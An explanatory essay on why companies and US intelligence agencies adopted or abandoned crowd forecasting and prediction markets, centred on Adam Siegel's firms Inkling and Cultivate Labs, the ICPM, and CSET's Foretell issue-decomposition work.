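# Adam Siegel on why governments and organizations adopt or resist crowd forecasting

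## How crowd forecasting works, and Siegel's first customers, 2006–2014

Adam Siegel co-founded and runs Cultivate Labs, a Chicago company that sells software and advice for crowd forecasting. Crowd forecasting means collecting many people's probability estimates of a future event and combining them into one. A drug company might ask its staff whether a regulator will approve a rival's product this year, and an intelligence agency might ask its analysts whether a government will fall. Siegel has spent twenty years trying to get organizations to ask such questions and use the answers, but many of the organizations that tried crowd forecasting have stopped.

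According to the Belfer Center's biography page *Adam Siegel*, Siegel spent a decade as a technology consultant at Accenture, founded Inkling Markets in 2006 with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, and went on to Cultivate Labs in 2014. Cultivate's customers include national-security agencies in the US and Europe, drug companies and investment banks. The company also wrote software for the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a classified play-money market for US government analysts, which had closed by the time of Siegel's interview in Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. Few people have watched so many organizations adopt or reject the method. Siegel also makes money when organizations adopt it, which is a good reason to check Siegel's account against outsiders' accounts where those exist.

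### From many guesses to one probability

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, a programme page from a University of Maryland laboratory, gives the example of forecasting whether organizers would cancel the 2022 Olympics. If one person puts the chance at 80%, another at 65%, and a third at 90%, the crowd forecast is the average, about 78%. People can change their estimates when news arrives, and the software recalculates the average. Most programmes also ask for a rationale, a written reason for the estimate, so that a decision-maker can see why the crowd's forecast changed.

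The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. The imaginary trio's 78% forecast would have scored (1 − 0.78)², or about 0.05, if the organizers had cancelled the Games. The Games went ahead, so it scored (0 − 0.78)², or about 0.61. One bad score proves little, since a 78% forecast should miss more than one time in five, and it takes many questions to tell skill from luck.

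Averaging works because the crowd's Brier score always equals the average of its members' scores minus the variance of their forecasts. In the cancellation case, the three individuals score 0.04, 0.12 and 0.01, which average to 0.058. The variance is 0.011, and the unrounded crowd forecast scores 0.047. So a crowd never does worse than its average member and does better whenever its members disagree, though it can easily do worse than its best member. In a blog post, Inkling Markets (2009) explained the business with a jar of jelly beans, where one guess is always off but the average of a hundred comes close. The company acknowledged that one woman's guess of $25,000 had ruined the story. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

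A prediction market instead produces a probability through trading. On Inkling's sites, a share paid $100 in play money if the event happened and nothing if it did not. Suppose a share in "the product ships by June" costs $50. An employee who thinks the chance is 70% values the share at $70 and buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which pushes it back down. Trading slows when nobody sees a bargain, and a manager can then read a price of $62 as a 62% chance. People who feel surer stake more, and people who have been right before have more to stake, so the price is roughly a weighted average of the traders' estimates.

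Inside a company there may be only twenty traders, and a buyer may find nobody to sell. Inkling got round this with an automated market maker, an algorithm that always stands ready to trade. It used a rule by the economist Robin Hanson, which sets the price of a "yes" share, as a fraction of its payout, at

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far and b is a constant that the organizer picks. A larger b means that it takes more buying to move the price. With b at 100 and shares that pay 1 unit, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% buys about 85 shares for about 51 units. If the event happens the trader gains 34 units, and otherwise loses all 51. That is a good bet for someone who really believes in 70% and a poor one for someone who believes in 50%, which is the whole trick: traders do best by moving the price to what they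 think.

### What Inkling sold

When Inkling opened for corporate business in June 2006, companies had hardly used prediction markets. Inkling Markets' *Corporate Sites* (2006) acknowledged this, named O'Reilly Media as an early project, and offered any company a private site within minutes. Inkling sold its service on speed, and the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle quoted Siegel telling customers that what had taken weeks or months two years earlier now took seconds. Inkling Markets (2007) reported that a free pilot programme brought in 20 new marketplaces within days of its announcement. The following March, Inkling (2008) added four pay-as-you-go plans for different numbers of traders and active markets. Lohr (2008), in *Betting to Improve the Odds*, reported that dozens of major corporations were testing markets, most of them in one or two departments. By January 2015, Washingtonian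 listed Chevron, Ford, Lockheed Martin and the Defense Department among Inkling's clients, along with intelligence agencies that Siegel would not discuss.

*Inkling* (Siegel, 2009), an article for *The Journal of Prediction Markets*, is the fullest account of what Siegel thought they were selling. It opens with an IT manager at an energy company who is rolling out Windows Vista to 10,000 people. The project is late and over budget, but the lieutenants of the three vice-presidents responsible for it are keeping this from them. Telling the vice-presidents directly would ruin the manager's career. The manager can hope for the best, send an anonymous note, or ask for money for consultants under a pretext. A market on the completion date would let everyone who knows about the delay trade on that knowledge anonymously, and the price would reflect it.

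Unlike most enthusiasts, who sold prediction markets on their accuracy, Siegel thought that learning what employees believed might matter just as much as accuracy, even when they were wrong. He intended the market to be an early-warning system, so Inkling urged clients to let anyone on staff post a question. One manufacturer with a research budget of several hundred million dollars wanted a credible way to kill projects that had become money pits.

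Two customers answered questions for the article. Cisco said its biggest difficulty was teaching employees how the markets worked and what they would gain from taking part. A global consumer-goods company said management resistance had delayed its start by a year, and that its next problem was learning to ask questions whose answers would be useful to decision-makers. Neither company gave a figure for what the markets had been worth, and Siegel's article doesn't give the number of pilots that became permanent.

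Inkling tended to measure success by participants' enthusiasm. Inkling Markets (2008) advised a client with a 250-person pilot to look beyond accuracy and consider whether people asked for new markets or quoted prices in the cafeteria. One of the suggested signs of success concerned decisions. In a survey after a retail chain's three-month pilot, Inkling Markets (2009) found that 97% of respondents meant to carry on trading. This result covers only the people who answered and is not evidence that their bosses used the prices.

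The forecasts were decent. Siegel checked more than 7,000 markets and found that prices tracked frequencies fairly closely. Answers priced at $10 came true about 10% of the time, and the largest gap was among answers priced between $40 and $50. Two economists, Cowgill and Zitzewitz, ran a better test using data from Ford and Koch Industries that Siegel's company helped them get. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013) compared Ford's market on weekly vehicle sales with the forecasts of Ford's in-house expert, over six models and thirteen weeks. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower, but the result is shaky because the test covered so few weeks. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in ten (p = 0.104). At Koch, where the markets covered topics such as commodity prices and inflation, the error was 8 to 9% lower than that of thresholds set by experts, on a much larger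 sample. A second Ford market, on which car features would please focus groups, badly overrated features with lukewarm support. Ford still used it, and said in 2011 that the trading had persuaded it to drop a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum.

By the end of this period the method worked tolerably well in at least some large firms, but this was not enough to keep it in use. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), when a fellow economist cited the study as proof that corporate markets work, Hanson replied that it depends on what one means by "worked", because the companies had discontinued the markets.

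### Why a manager might not want to know

In 2009, Siegel wrote that the people who had survived by mastering office politics would fight crowd forecasting hardest, because they were about to lose control of information they used to manipulate.

Suppose a manager has told a vice-president that a product will ship in June. The company opens a market on that date, and the price settles at $30. The vice-president and everyone else with a login can now see a forecast that contradicts the plan and that the manager cannot edit. The manager, whose name is on the plan, has to explain the gap months before the deadline would have forced the conversation, while the employees who sold remain anonymous. When June comes, anyone can look up what the crowd thought and what the manager promised.

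In *Introduction to Special Issue on Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, Strumpf (2009) points out that firms have middle managers partly to keep executives from being overwhelmed by detail, and that managers who decide what to report to executives can leave out whatever looks bad. In a sceptical reply to Siegel in the same issue, Rhode added that top executives will be happy to learn whether a deadline will slip, but less pleased with a market on when layoffs will begin or how long the president will last.

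Inkling's salespeople constantly met prospective clients who did not want to embarrass anyone, according to an unsigned post by Inkling Markets (2008). Some would not ask about a project milestone because they feared the answer. The writer reviewed notes from recent sales conversations and found that the companies most afraid of exposure were struggling or famously bureaucratic, while those that said yes were habitual innovators or had a maverick in charge. But the writer was classifying prospects after the fact, and a company probably does look more bureaucratic to a vendor it has just turned down.

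Stronger evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who know of four companies where senior management had a market shut or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that most readers would recognise, though Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name it. Even so, fear of embarrassment is only one possible explanation. Management may already have known about the trouble, in which case the market mainly lowered staff morale. Or a reliable forecast of failure may have counted as inside information, which would require the company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell its shareholders early.

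Some managers take unwelcome forecasts well. At Google, which built its own forecasting software, a senior executive told a company meeting that the firm had missed the same hiring goal six quarters in a row and that its internal market had predicted this. The executive also joked about the shocking lack of brown-nosing. Google changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

### Politics, or not worth the trouble?

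Siegel's article gives three reasons why pilots fail: senior managers are scared, the questions can't be settled or have no value to the business, and there are too few traders (some companies wanted to run a pilot with five to seven friends). Only the first reason is political, and people who advise companies against internal markets tend to base their case on the other two.

The most thorough version of that case is *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, an October 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart. All three sell forecasting services, so they are hardly hostile to the idea. They advise against company-wide markets, except for narrow uses, but acknowledge that little is known and are much surer that companies drop these markets than of why. They argue that a forecast is valuable only to the extent that it improves a decision. An accurate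 sales forecast does not by itself increase sales, and a forecast that a project will run late is useless if the team would have worked the same weekends anyway.

But Siegel estimated that running the market takes one or two people 8 to 12 hours a week for the first three months, and 2 to 4 hours a week after that. This estimate covers only the people who run the market. In the report's example, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour spend one to four hours each on a single question, so their time costs between $1,000 and $40,000.

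The three disagree somewhat. Sempere thinks high overhead and low usefulness explain more than status games do, and notes that companies gladly buy machine-learning software that forecasts sales or staff turnover. That's a fair point, but the forecasts from such software typically go to the manager who bought it, while everyone in the office can see a market's price. Yagudin worries more about morale and the social fabric. Lifland is unsure how much to infer from the abandoned trials, since managers may have neglected markets that threatened them. For firms that still want an internal forecasting competition and don't mind the price, the report suggests Cultivate Labs.

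Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project (a large US government-funded forecasting study), more bluntly calls forecasters' emphasis on politics self-serving in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. Leaders come to Story keen to set up a market, and Story tells nearly all of them not to. A tournament needs precise questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile of a given range by October, but the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea. Most staff do not enjoy forecasting, and a serious effort costs at least six figures. Story's own organization, the Swift Centre, sells an alternative, so Story too has a commercial interest in the advice.

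On the other side are remarks that Hanson published on Overcoming Bias in *Prediction Market Quotes*. An adviser to a G7 head of state supposedly called a market experiment a success but cancelled it because it interfered with the government's ability to "shape the narrative". A bank's chief executive would not let anyone else tell the board about unexploded bombs. These are second-hand anecdotes from unnamed people, relayed by someone who had spent years promoting prediction markets. One reader noted that the banker's praise for a "crowdsourced real-time risk radar" sounds more like the salesman than the customer. Another commenter asked the better question of why, if most chief executives feel this way, the few who welcome the truth don't beat them.

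The two explanations predict different things. If politics were the only obstacle, markets on outside events, such as the price of spandex in China, should have spread widely, because their forecasts embarrass nobody at the firm. Koch ran such markets for almost five years, and 57 of its 58 invitees took part, but they did not become standard practice elsewhere. Yagudin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because firms can already look up a market price for many outside variables. If low value were the only obstacle, managers would let markets fade from disuse, and nobody senior would bother to have one closed just after it forecast bad news.

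Politics can also be the reason a market has little value. In *Morale Markets vs Decision Markets*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that managers tolerate markets on fun topics, which tell them little, while markets on important decisions are politically sensitive. If a firm vetoes every awkward question, the remaining ones won't be worth employees' time. Story largely concedes this by making an exception for settings where people have strong incentives to lie, as on the Vista project. Siegel said in 2009 that insular, political companies need markets most and are the hardest to get them into, so the real disagreement is over how many organizations are like this and whether any of them would allow a market.

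Upkeep and weak questions seem the more likely cause when an ordinary pilot is abandoned. According to Yagudin and colleagues, Google's markets stopped when their main advocates left the company, as can happen when a project depends on volunteers. Google later started a new one. They give a similar account of Hewlett-Packard and its academic partners, but that case is less clear, since Lohr found the firm's purchasing unit running markets on memory-chip prices in 2008. Deliberate closure is rarer and more telling, though nobody has counted how often it happens.

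Siegel continued to stress the role of culture, and by 2015 was making the same point about governments as well as companies. Siegel told Washingtonian that in both, "it is just not welcome to report bad information". When asked what the intelligence agencies were doing with Inkling's software, Siegel would not confirm that the agencies were using it.

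## Why US intelligence analysts made little use of crowd forecasts, 2010–2020

By then, US intelligence agencies had been running a prediction market for more than four years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, opened the ICPM on their classified network in 2010, in partnership with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) describes a voluntary market for government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. Participants traded points, because real money might have created conflicts of interest, and could win only a high place on a leaderboard.

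The real questions are secret, but in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) made up one in the same style, about whether two armed groups in Country X will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. The resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for deciding the outcome, require at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least 10 on each side. The administrators settled most such questions from ordinary news reports.

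According to Washingtonian, Siegel became involved after IARPA officials contacted him and he received an invitation to the Virginia offices of MITRE, a non-profit that manages research centres for the government. Cultivate Labs' software for the market came later, and Inkling's role in the early years is less clear. Siegel does not seem to have said publicly how analysts and their managers received the ICPM. His closest comment is his 2015 remark that neither governments nor companies welcome bad news.

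*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the US intelligence community's prediction market. But one of the paper's interviewees estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

### A number nobody signed

A policymaker would normally learn about the danger in Country X from a finished report. A specialist drafts it, colleagues and managers review it, and on important subjects analysts from several agencies must agree on the text. The forecast is written in words. The directive on analytic standards gives analysts seven approved terms for likelihood, and "likely" covers probabilities from 55 to 80%. Michael Birmingham, a spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence, told Washingtonian that analysts use "estimative language"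 and that the job is "not like picking the winner of the Preakness".

Suppose the analysts judge in their report that a major clash is likely, while the ICPM price is 20%. A policymaker who sees both will want to know why they differ. The analysts can defend their judgement because they wrote down their reasoning and their agency endorsed it. Nobody endorsed the 20% forecast, and although traders could post rationales on the ICPM, nobody systematically turned these into an explanation. The lead analyst therefore has to explain a forecast made by people they don't know.

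Some of the forecasters on the market may be junior. An analyst who wants to change an agency's line normally has to persuade the people who review the report, but on the market even a new analyst who thinks the line is wrong can trade against it. Rank gives a forecast no extra weight there, which is why one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees called crowd forecasting a "disruptive analytic method".

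In January, the administrators settle the question, and everyone who traded on it gains or loses points. The report is much harder to score. Stastny and Lehner asked experienced analysts to read real reports and write down the probabilities the reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, two readers of the same report gave probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart.

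Reformers want forecasts scored because an agency can't identify its most accurate forecasters without a record of who was right. Jason Matheny, who started IARPA's main forecasting tournament, told Washingtonian that people with the traditional markers of expertise are typically not the most accurate forecasters.

A score looks more dangerous to analysts. An analyst who makes ten perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts a year still has about a one in eight chance of getting four or more wrong. A specialist on one country makes too few forecasts for this bad luck to average out, and an inquiry into an intelligence failure will look at the one forecast that failed. An analyst who wrote "likely" instead of "80%" at least has room to argue afterwards.

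Analysts had some reason to fear being scored. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked with IARPA, told Washingtonian that agencies were blamed for missing the 11 September attacks and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that were not there. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees could see why mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about a system that kept a record of their errors. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, cites earlier research in which intelligence forecasts were more underconfident on matters of greater policy importance, and suggests that pressure to answer for mistakes might be the reason. The thousands of people who joined a market that scored them were volunteers playing for points, so their willingness doesn't show that analysts would accept a score in their performance reviews.

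### Was the market more accurate than the reports?

Analysts had good reason to ignore the ICPM if its forecasts were no better than the ones they already wrote. Stastny and Lehner, with IARPA funding, compared the two. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports dating from October 2012 to May 2014, rewrote them as questions and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and estimated the probability they implied for each question. Few people had access to such sensitive documents, so most questions had only two or three readers.

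The market's probabilities were more accurate than those from the reports. They differed from the outcome by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.416 for the reports. This means the average probability assigned to what actually happened was about 70% in the market and about 58% in the reports.

Traders also had fresher news, because a report's questions went up on the market 13 to 237 days after publication. To test whether this explained the market's lead, Stastny and Lehner asked the readers what each report implied in light of events since then, and the reports' error only fell to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest where the delay was longest, but if fresher news were the explanation, we would expect the opposite. Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated, though. Only 4 of the 15 events that the market put at around 70% happened, and only 8 of the 24 that the reports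 put at around 70%.

Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, objected to how the readers inferred probabilities from the reports. Each reader had written down a personal forecast just before opening the report, and people find it hard to ignore a number they already have in mind. Stastny and Lehner had considered this and judged the effect small. Mandel reanalysed their data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports. On his view, the study had compared the market with five analysts' opinions rather than with the reports. The correlation probably overstates the problem, since a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree anyway.

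Mandel's other result is less favorable to crowds. A handful of analysts, forecasting alone before they read the report, did about as well as the ICPM, a market with several hundred regular traders. The analysts' personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194 and the ICPM scored 0.188, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. The forecasts they attributed to the reports scored 0.252.

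Mandel concluded that it was too soon to tell whether the market beat traditional analysis, and that seems right as a judgment about crowds. But a policymaker reading a report has to infer the odds from its prose, as the five readers did. If experienced analysts lose accuracy when they do this, policymakers probably do too. A percentage would help them whether it came from a crowd or from the report's author.

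The reports were still worth reading. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from a report's apparent forecast after reading it, and in 32 of these the new estimate was better. These cases are a small part of the data, but Stastny and Lehner reasonably took them as a sign that readers learned something from the analysis even when the forecast was poor. They suggested using crowds to forecast what will happen and written reports to explain why.

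Mandel wanted a better-controlled trial that gave the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Some analysts would use the seven approved terms to express likelihood, and others would use numbers. The trial would be easy to design, but Mandel noted that agencies rarely allow such tests.

A more famous statistic is also inconclusive. Washingtonian reported that the best amateurs in the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament, were roughly 30% more accurate than their counterparts in the agency, though Mellers had only heard this. Ciocca and colleagues instead say that the project beat the government's classified prediction market by 25 to 30%. By that account, the statistic compares two crowds and is little evidence of how either compares with a finished report.

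### Whose job was it?

Whatever its exact edge, the market was accurate enough that one would expect more than 10 to 20 citations in a decade. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national-security professionals about this between June 2021 and May 2022. They approached people with links to the ICPM, the Good Judgment Project or their own academic work, some of whom suggested colleagues. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, with a median of 12 years in government.

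Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of how well the platforms worked in 48%. Only two people mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and only two mentioned distrust of methods they couldn't follow.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Samotin and colleagues drew them mainly from answers to a question about how to make future programmes permanent, and inferred what had gone wrong from what people would do next time. The sample also included only people who already knew about the platforms, and it probably left out analysts who tried the market once, found it confusing and never returned.

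Part of the bureaucratic problem was that the ICPM had no owner. One interviewee said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took on the job of getting the market's forecasts into reports, then handed the programme back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research remit. Funding ran out in 2020.

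Decision-makers had trouble seeing how to use the probabilities. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought that forecasting enthusiasts had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". These objections are stronger than a dislike of numbers, but the first is surely too sweeping, since a government might well evacuate an embassy at 40% and wait at 20%.

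Some analysts, like some of their readers, did not know the platforms' track record. One former analyst did not know that the market was valuable and thought it was a pastime for "people who were bored". Sourcing rules were another obstacle. Finished reports have to document their sources, and one interviewee said the ICPM's output was hard to cite in a way that met the rules.

Most interviewees who complained about lack of interest thought the solution was a senior champion, such as an under-secretary with a budget, who would ask to see the crowd forecast and so give analysts a reason to include it. Sixty per cent of interviewees went further and would have required analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others warned that a requirement would lead to box-ticking or resentment.

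Some of this fits Siegel's explanation well. Several interviewees described nervous middle managers and threats to rank, which recalls Siegel's 2009 warning about office politics. Siegel also listed questions of no practical value among the reasons company pilots fail, which is close to what the interviewees said about decision-makers.

But the 60% figure overstates the support for Siegel's view that organizations don't want bad news. Among the interviewees that Samotin and colleagues quote under bureaucratic politics, about as many complain that nobody was responsible for crowd forecasting as complain that it threatened someone. None of them describes a superior suppressing an unwelcome forecast, which happened at some companies. Foreign events are also less embarrassing to analysts than a late product is to the people who promised it on time, because analysts didn't promise that a country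 would stay calm. A market price can still embarrass an agency, however, if it contradicts the agency's published judgement. Neglect seems to explain more of the ICPM's record than hostility does, though the two are hard to separate because senior officials have no reason to attack a market they don't read.

### Proposals for another attempt

Ciocca and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's policy centre Perry World House, offered a remedy for most of these barriers. Horowitz worked on both their paper and the interview study, so the paper does not independently confirm the study. They point out that some earlier programmes advanced the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind. Better forecasts are also less tangible than a stealth aircraft, so policymakers find it harder to see the benefit.

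Ciocca and colleagues would house a new platform in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence, and add probabilities and forecasts to the guidelines that analysts follow. Forecasts would appear as percentages, with some context to help readers interpret them. The platform would have classified and unclassified versions, possibly open to allies. Ciocca and colleagues also prefer polls, in which forecasters type in a probability, to markets, which are harder to use. But hardly anyone in the interview study blamed difficulty of use, so the proposals for a central office and new guidelines address the bigger problem.

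MITRE, which had brought Siegel to that first meeting, published its own proposal in 2023. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Stratman, Patel and Scannell recommend that the agencies add a large crowd-forecasting platform to their existing tools, because it would make analysts' judgements more transparent and rigorous. Those qualities appeal to reformers, but a nervous analyst may expect more scorekeeping.

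*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, is closer to Siegel on the cause. According to the memo, earlier efforts to bring forecasting training and probabilities into intelligence analysis failed largely because of internal politics. But it also criticises IARPA's tournaments for choosing questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more relevant to policy, and recommends that decision-makers help write the next set.

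The most cautious proposal came from RAND, the policy research institute, in May 2026. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to the structured techniques that analysts already use to test their judgements, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a group argues the adversary's side. An analyst might work through several scenarios for Country X, then estimate the probability of an event that would show which one was unfolding. An agency can accept this much more easily than a competing probability from a market, because its analyst still writes the forecast and the agency still issues it under its name. The proposal would not remove the fear of being blamed when a sound forecast gives an event an 80% chance and the event doesn't happen.

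## Writing useful questions and keeping forecasters, 2020–2023

In 2020, as the classified market's funding ran out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank in Washington, launched Foretell. The website used Cultivate's software and let members of the public forecast developments in technology and security. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that Cultivate ran with ARLIS, the Maryland laboratory. INFER listed the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State Departments among the policymakers it supported.

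Critics said the questions in IARPA's tournaments were easy to settle but often of little use to policymakers, and CSET wanted to avoid this problem. A crowd can forecast whether China will fire on another country's ship in the South China Sea within six months, but officials planning a budget want to know whether relations with China will get worse. Page (2021) points out in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* that a 7% chance of conflict doesn't tell a policymaker whether to worry more or less than before.

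### From one big question to many small ones

CSET and Cultivate's solution was issue decomposition, breaking a broad policy question into drivers and the drivers into signals that people can forecast. The idea draws on *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a founder of the Good Judgment Project. Scenario planners help a government prepare for several possible futures without saying which is most likely, while forecasters give probabilities only for narrow events in the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed asking clusters of narrow questions whose answers would give early signs of which future was coming.

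*Issue Decomposition* (2022), from INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, credits Cultivate with making this a standard process and refers readers to a blog post by Siegel for the history. CSET also thanked Siegel for input on its first paper about the method.

ARLIS gives the example of asking how green trends will affect oil and gas firms. The organizers first list the drivers, which here are tougher regulation, changes in energy production and growing use of electric vehicles. They split any driver that is still too broad into sub-drivers. Then they look for signals, the events or figures that show which way each driver is moving. For electric vehicles, one signal might be their share of new-car sales. To turn that signal into a forecast question, the organizers name a country, a year and the dataset that will determine the answer.

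In recomposition, the reverse step, the organizers work out what the forecasts jointly imply about each driver, and then about the original question. Managers and subject experts help judge how the pieces interact. Software can average the forecasts of electric-car sales, for example, but someone has to decide how much those sales matter to an oil company. The organizers may present the result as a dashboard, a written report or an index that combines several forecasts into one number.

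### Three futures for 2025

In October 2020, CSET published a full example, *Future Indices*, in which Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three ways that AI and US–China relations might develop by 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while tensions rise. In "Virtually Integrated", it booms as tensions ease and companies hire remote workers around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy weakens and AI companies come to rely on defence money. *Future Indices* left out a fourth combination, in which tensions ease and the industry declines, because experts thought it unlikely.

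Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters at the time, mostly graduate students. CSET showed them the past values of each signal and asked for future ones. It then compared the crowd forecast with a projection that simply extended the historical trend, using a measure called trend departure:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% range

The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the range, $156 billion, gave a trend departure of −0.9. The division stops a volatile figure from looking more surprising than it is. Since falling trade suggests rising tensions, CSET counted this as 0.9 in favour of higher tensions, then averaged the signals for each driver.

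| Driver | Signals and their trend departures | Average | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | Less trade (0.9), fewer Chinese O visas (1.1), worse US opinion of China (0.5), more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0) | 0.6 | Tense Balance, Domestic |
| Rising Defense Department AI spending | Contracts (0.4), grants (0) | 0.2 | Tense Balance, Domestic |
| Rising commercial AI investment | Big-tech revenue (0.3), private tech fundraising (0.3), machine-learning job postings (0) | 0.2 | Tense Balance, Virtually Integrated |
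| Rising skilled migration | Big-tech H-1B visas (−0.3) | −0.3 | Domestic |
| Growing remote tech work | Remote software jobs (5.2) | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated |

Page and colleagues saw a close contest between the two futures in which tensions rise. That is fair if one counts the drivers moving in the direction each future called for, which were all three for Tense Balance, three of five for Domestic & Securitized, and two of five for Virtually Integrated. If one adds up the sizes of the departures instead, Virtually Integrated comes out far ahead, because the 5.2 for remote jobs is larger than all the others combined. That number is presumably due more to the pandemic than to any thaw with China.

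CSET chose not to calculate a score for each future because it thought this would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the signals. This was sensible, but it means readers have to weight the signals themselves. Weights also affect the average within a driver. If trade counts for half of US–China tensions and the airspace incursions for only a tenth, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Do the signals track the big question?

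By March 2021, 16 of Foretell's signals had an outcome. CSET found that the crowd's average error was 0.28 on the trend-departure scale, compared with 0.54 for the projections. The crowd did better on nine signals, worse on two and about the same on five. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the true figure was $560 billion, so the crowd was right that trade would fall below the projection but overestimated by how much.

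Most of the crowd's lead comes from three signals: remote software jobs, O-1 visas for Chinese nationals and news coverage of privacy. The pandemic probably affected the jobs and the visas, and a projection from past data could not have accounted for it. Noticing such events is a strength of human forecasters, though they may have a smaller advantage in a calmer year. CSET also warned that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer.

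None of this tests whether the signals track the answer to the big question. Trade and visa numbers can fall because two governments are quarrelling or because a virus has closed ports and consulates.

Page tried to solve this by basing the breakdown on how policymakers already think. The question was whether relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve over five years. Page interviewed 17 people from the department, industry and academia, and drew 19 signals from what they said. The 17 then made their own forecasts, as did 382 people on Foretell.

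Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve. They forecast higher big-tech revenue, larger defence contracts for those companies and more public confidence in the military than the other seven did. The crowd agreed with the seven on all three. With so few people and so many signals, chance alone could easily produce one of these gaps, but the crowd's disagreement on all three still gives the optimists some reason to reconsider.

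Nearly half of the optimists thought that a stronger US tech sector would improve the relationship, and none of the other seven agreed. The crowd could not settle this disagreement, because even a perfect forecast of the sector's growth would leave them disagreeing about its effect on the relationship.

INFER made such breakdowns a regular product. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists several reports from 2022 on whether the US would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics, and others on which countries would become more competitive in AI. *Cultivate Forecasts Overview*, a summary of Cultivate's own case studies by the software directory Cuspera, says the microelectronics work was for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and took a year of workshops, research and expert review. The summary doesn't mention any resulting policy change.

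RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus later published a more elaborate method. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman set out five steps:

1. Agree on the issue, the timeline and who will use the work.
2. Develop scenarios, break them into drivers and signals, and write forecast questions.
3. Arrange the questions on a map by driver and priority.
4. Feed the forecasts and rationales back into the scenarios as they change.
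5. Brief policymakers on the results, then repeat the process.

They also filter questions by the value of information, preferring those whose answers could change a decision. If an outcome contradicts a key assumption, the team revises the breakdown. Foretell's 5.2 for remote work is the kind of result that should prompt such a review.

Breaking up a question doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* cites critics who think the technique reliably makes events look too unlikely. For example, if someone splits an event into six steps and gives each an 80% chance, multiplying those chances yields 26%, which is too low if success at one step makes the next more likely. CSET avoided this problem by averaging signals instead of multiplying probabilities.

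### Keeping people forecasting

A breakdown with 19 signals needs volunteers who will answer 19 questions, some of them dull, and keep updating their answers for months. Foretell had nearly 2,000 registered forecasters at the time of the Silicon Valley study, but after about two months only 382 had forecast on any of the study's questions.

Foretell ranked people on a leaderboard by relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's on the same questions. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Each season had its own leaderboard, which gave latecomers a chance to rank well.

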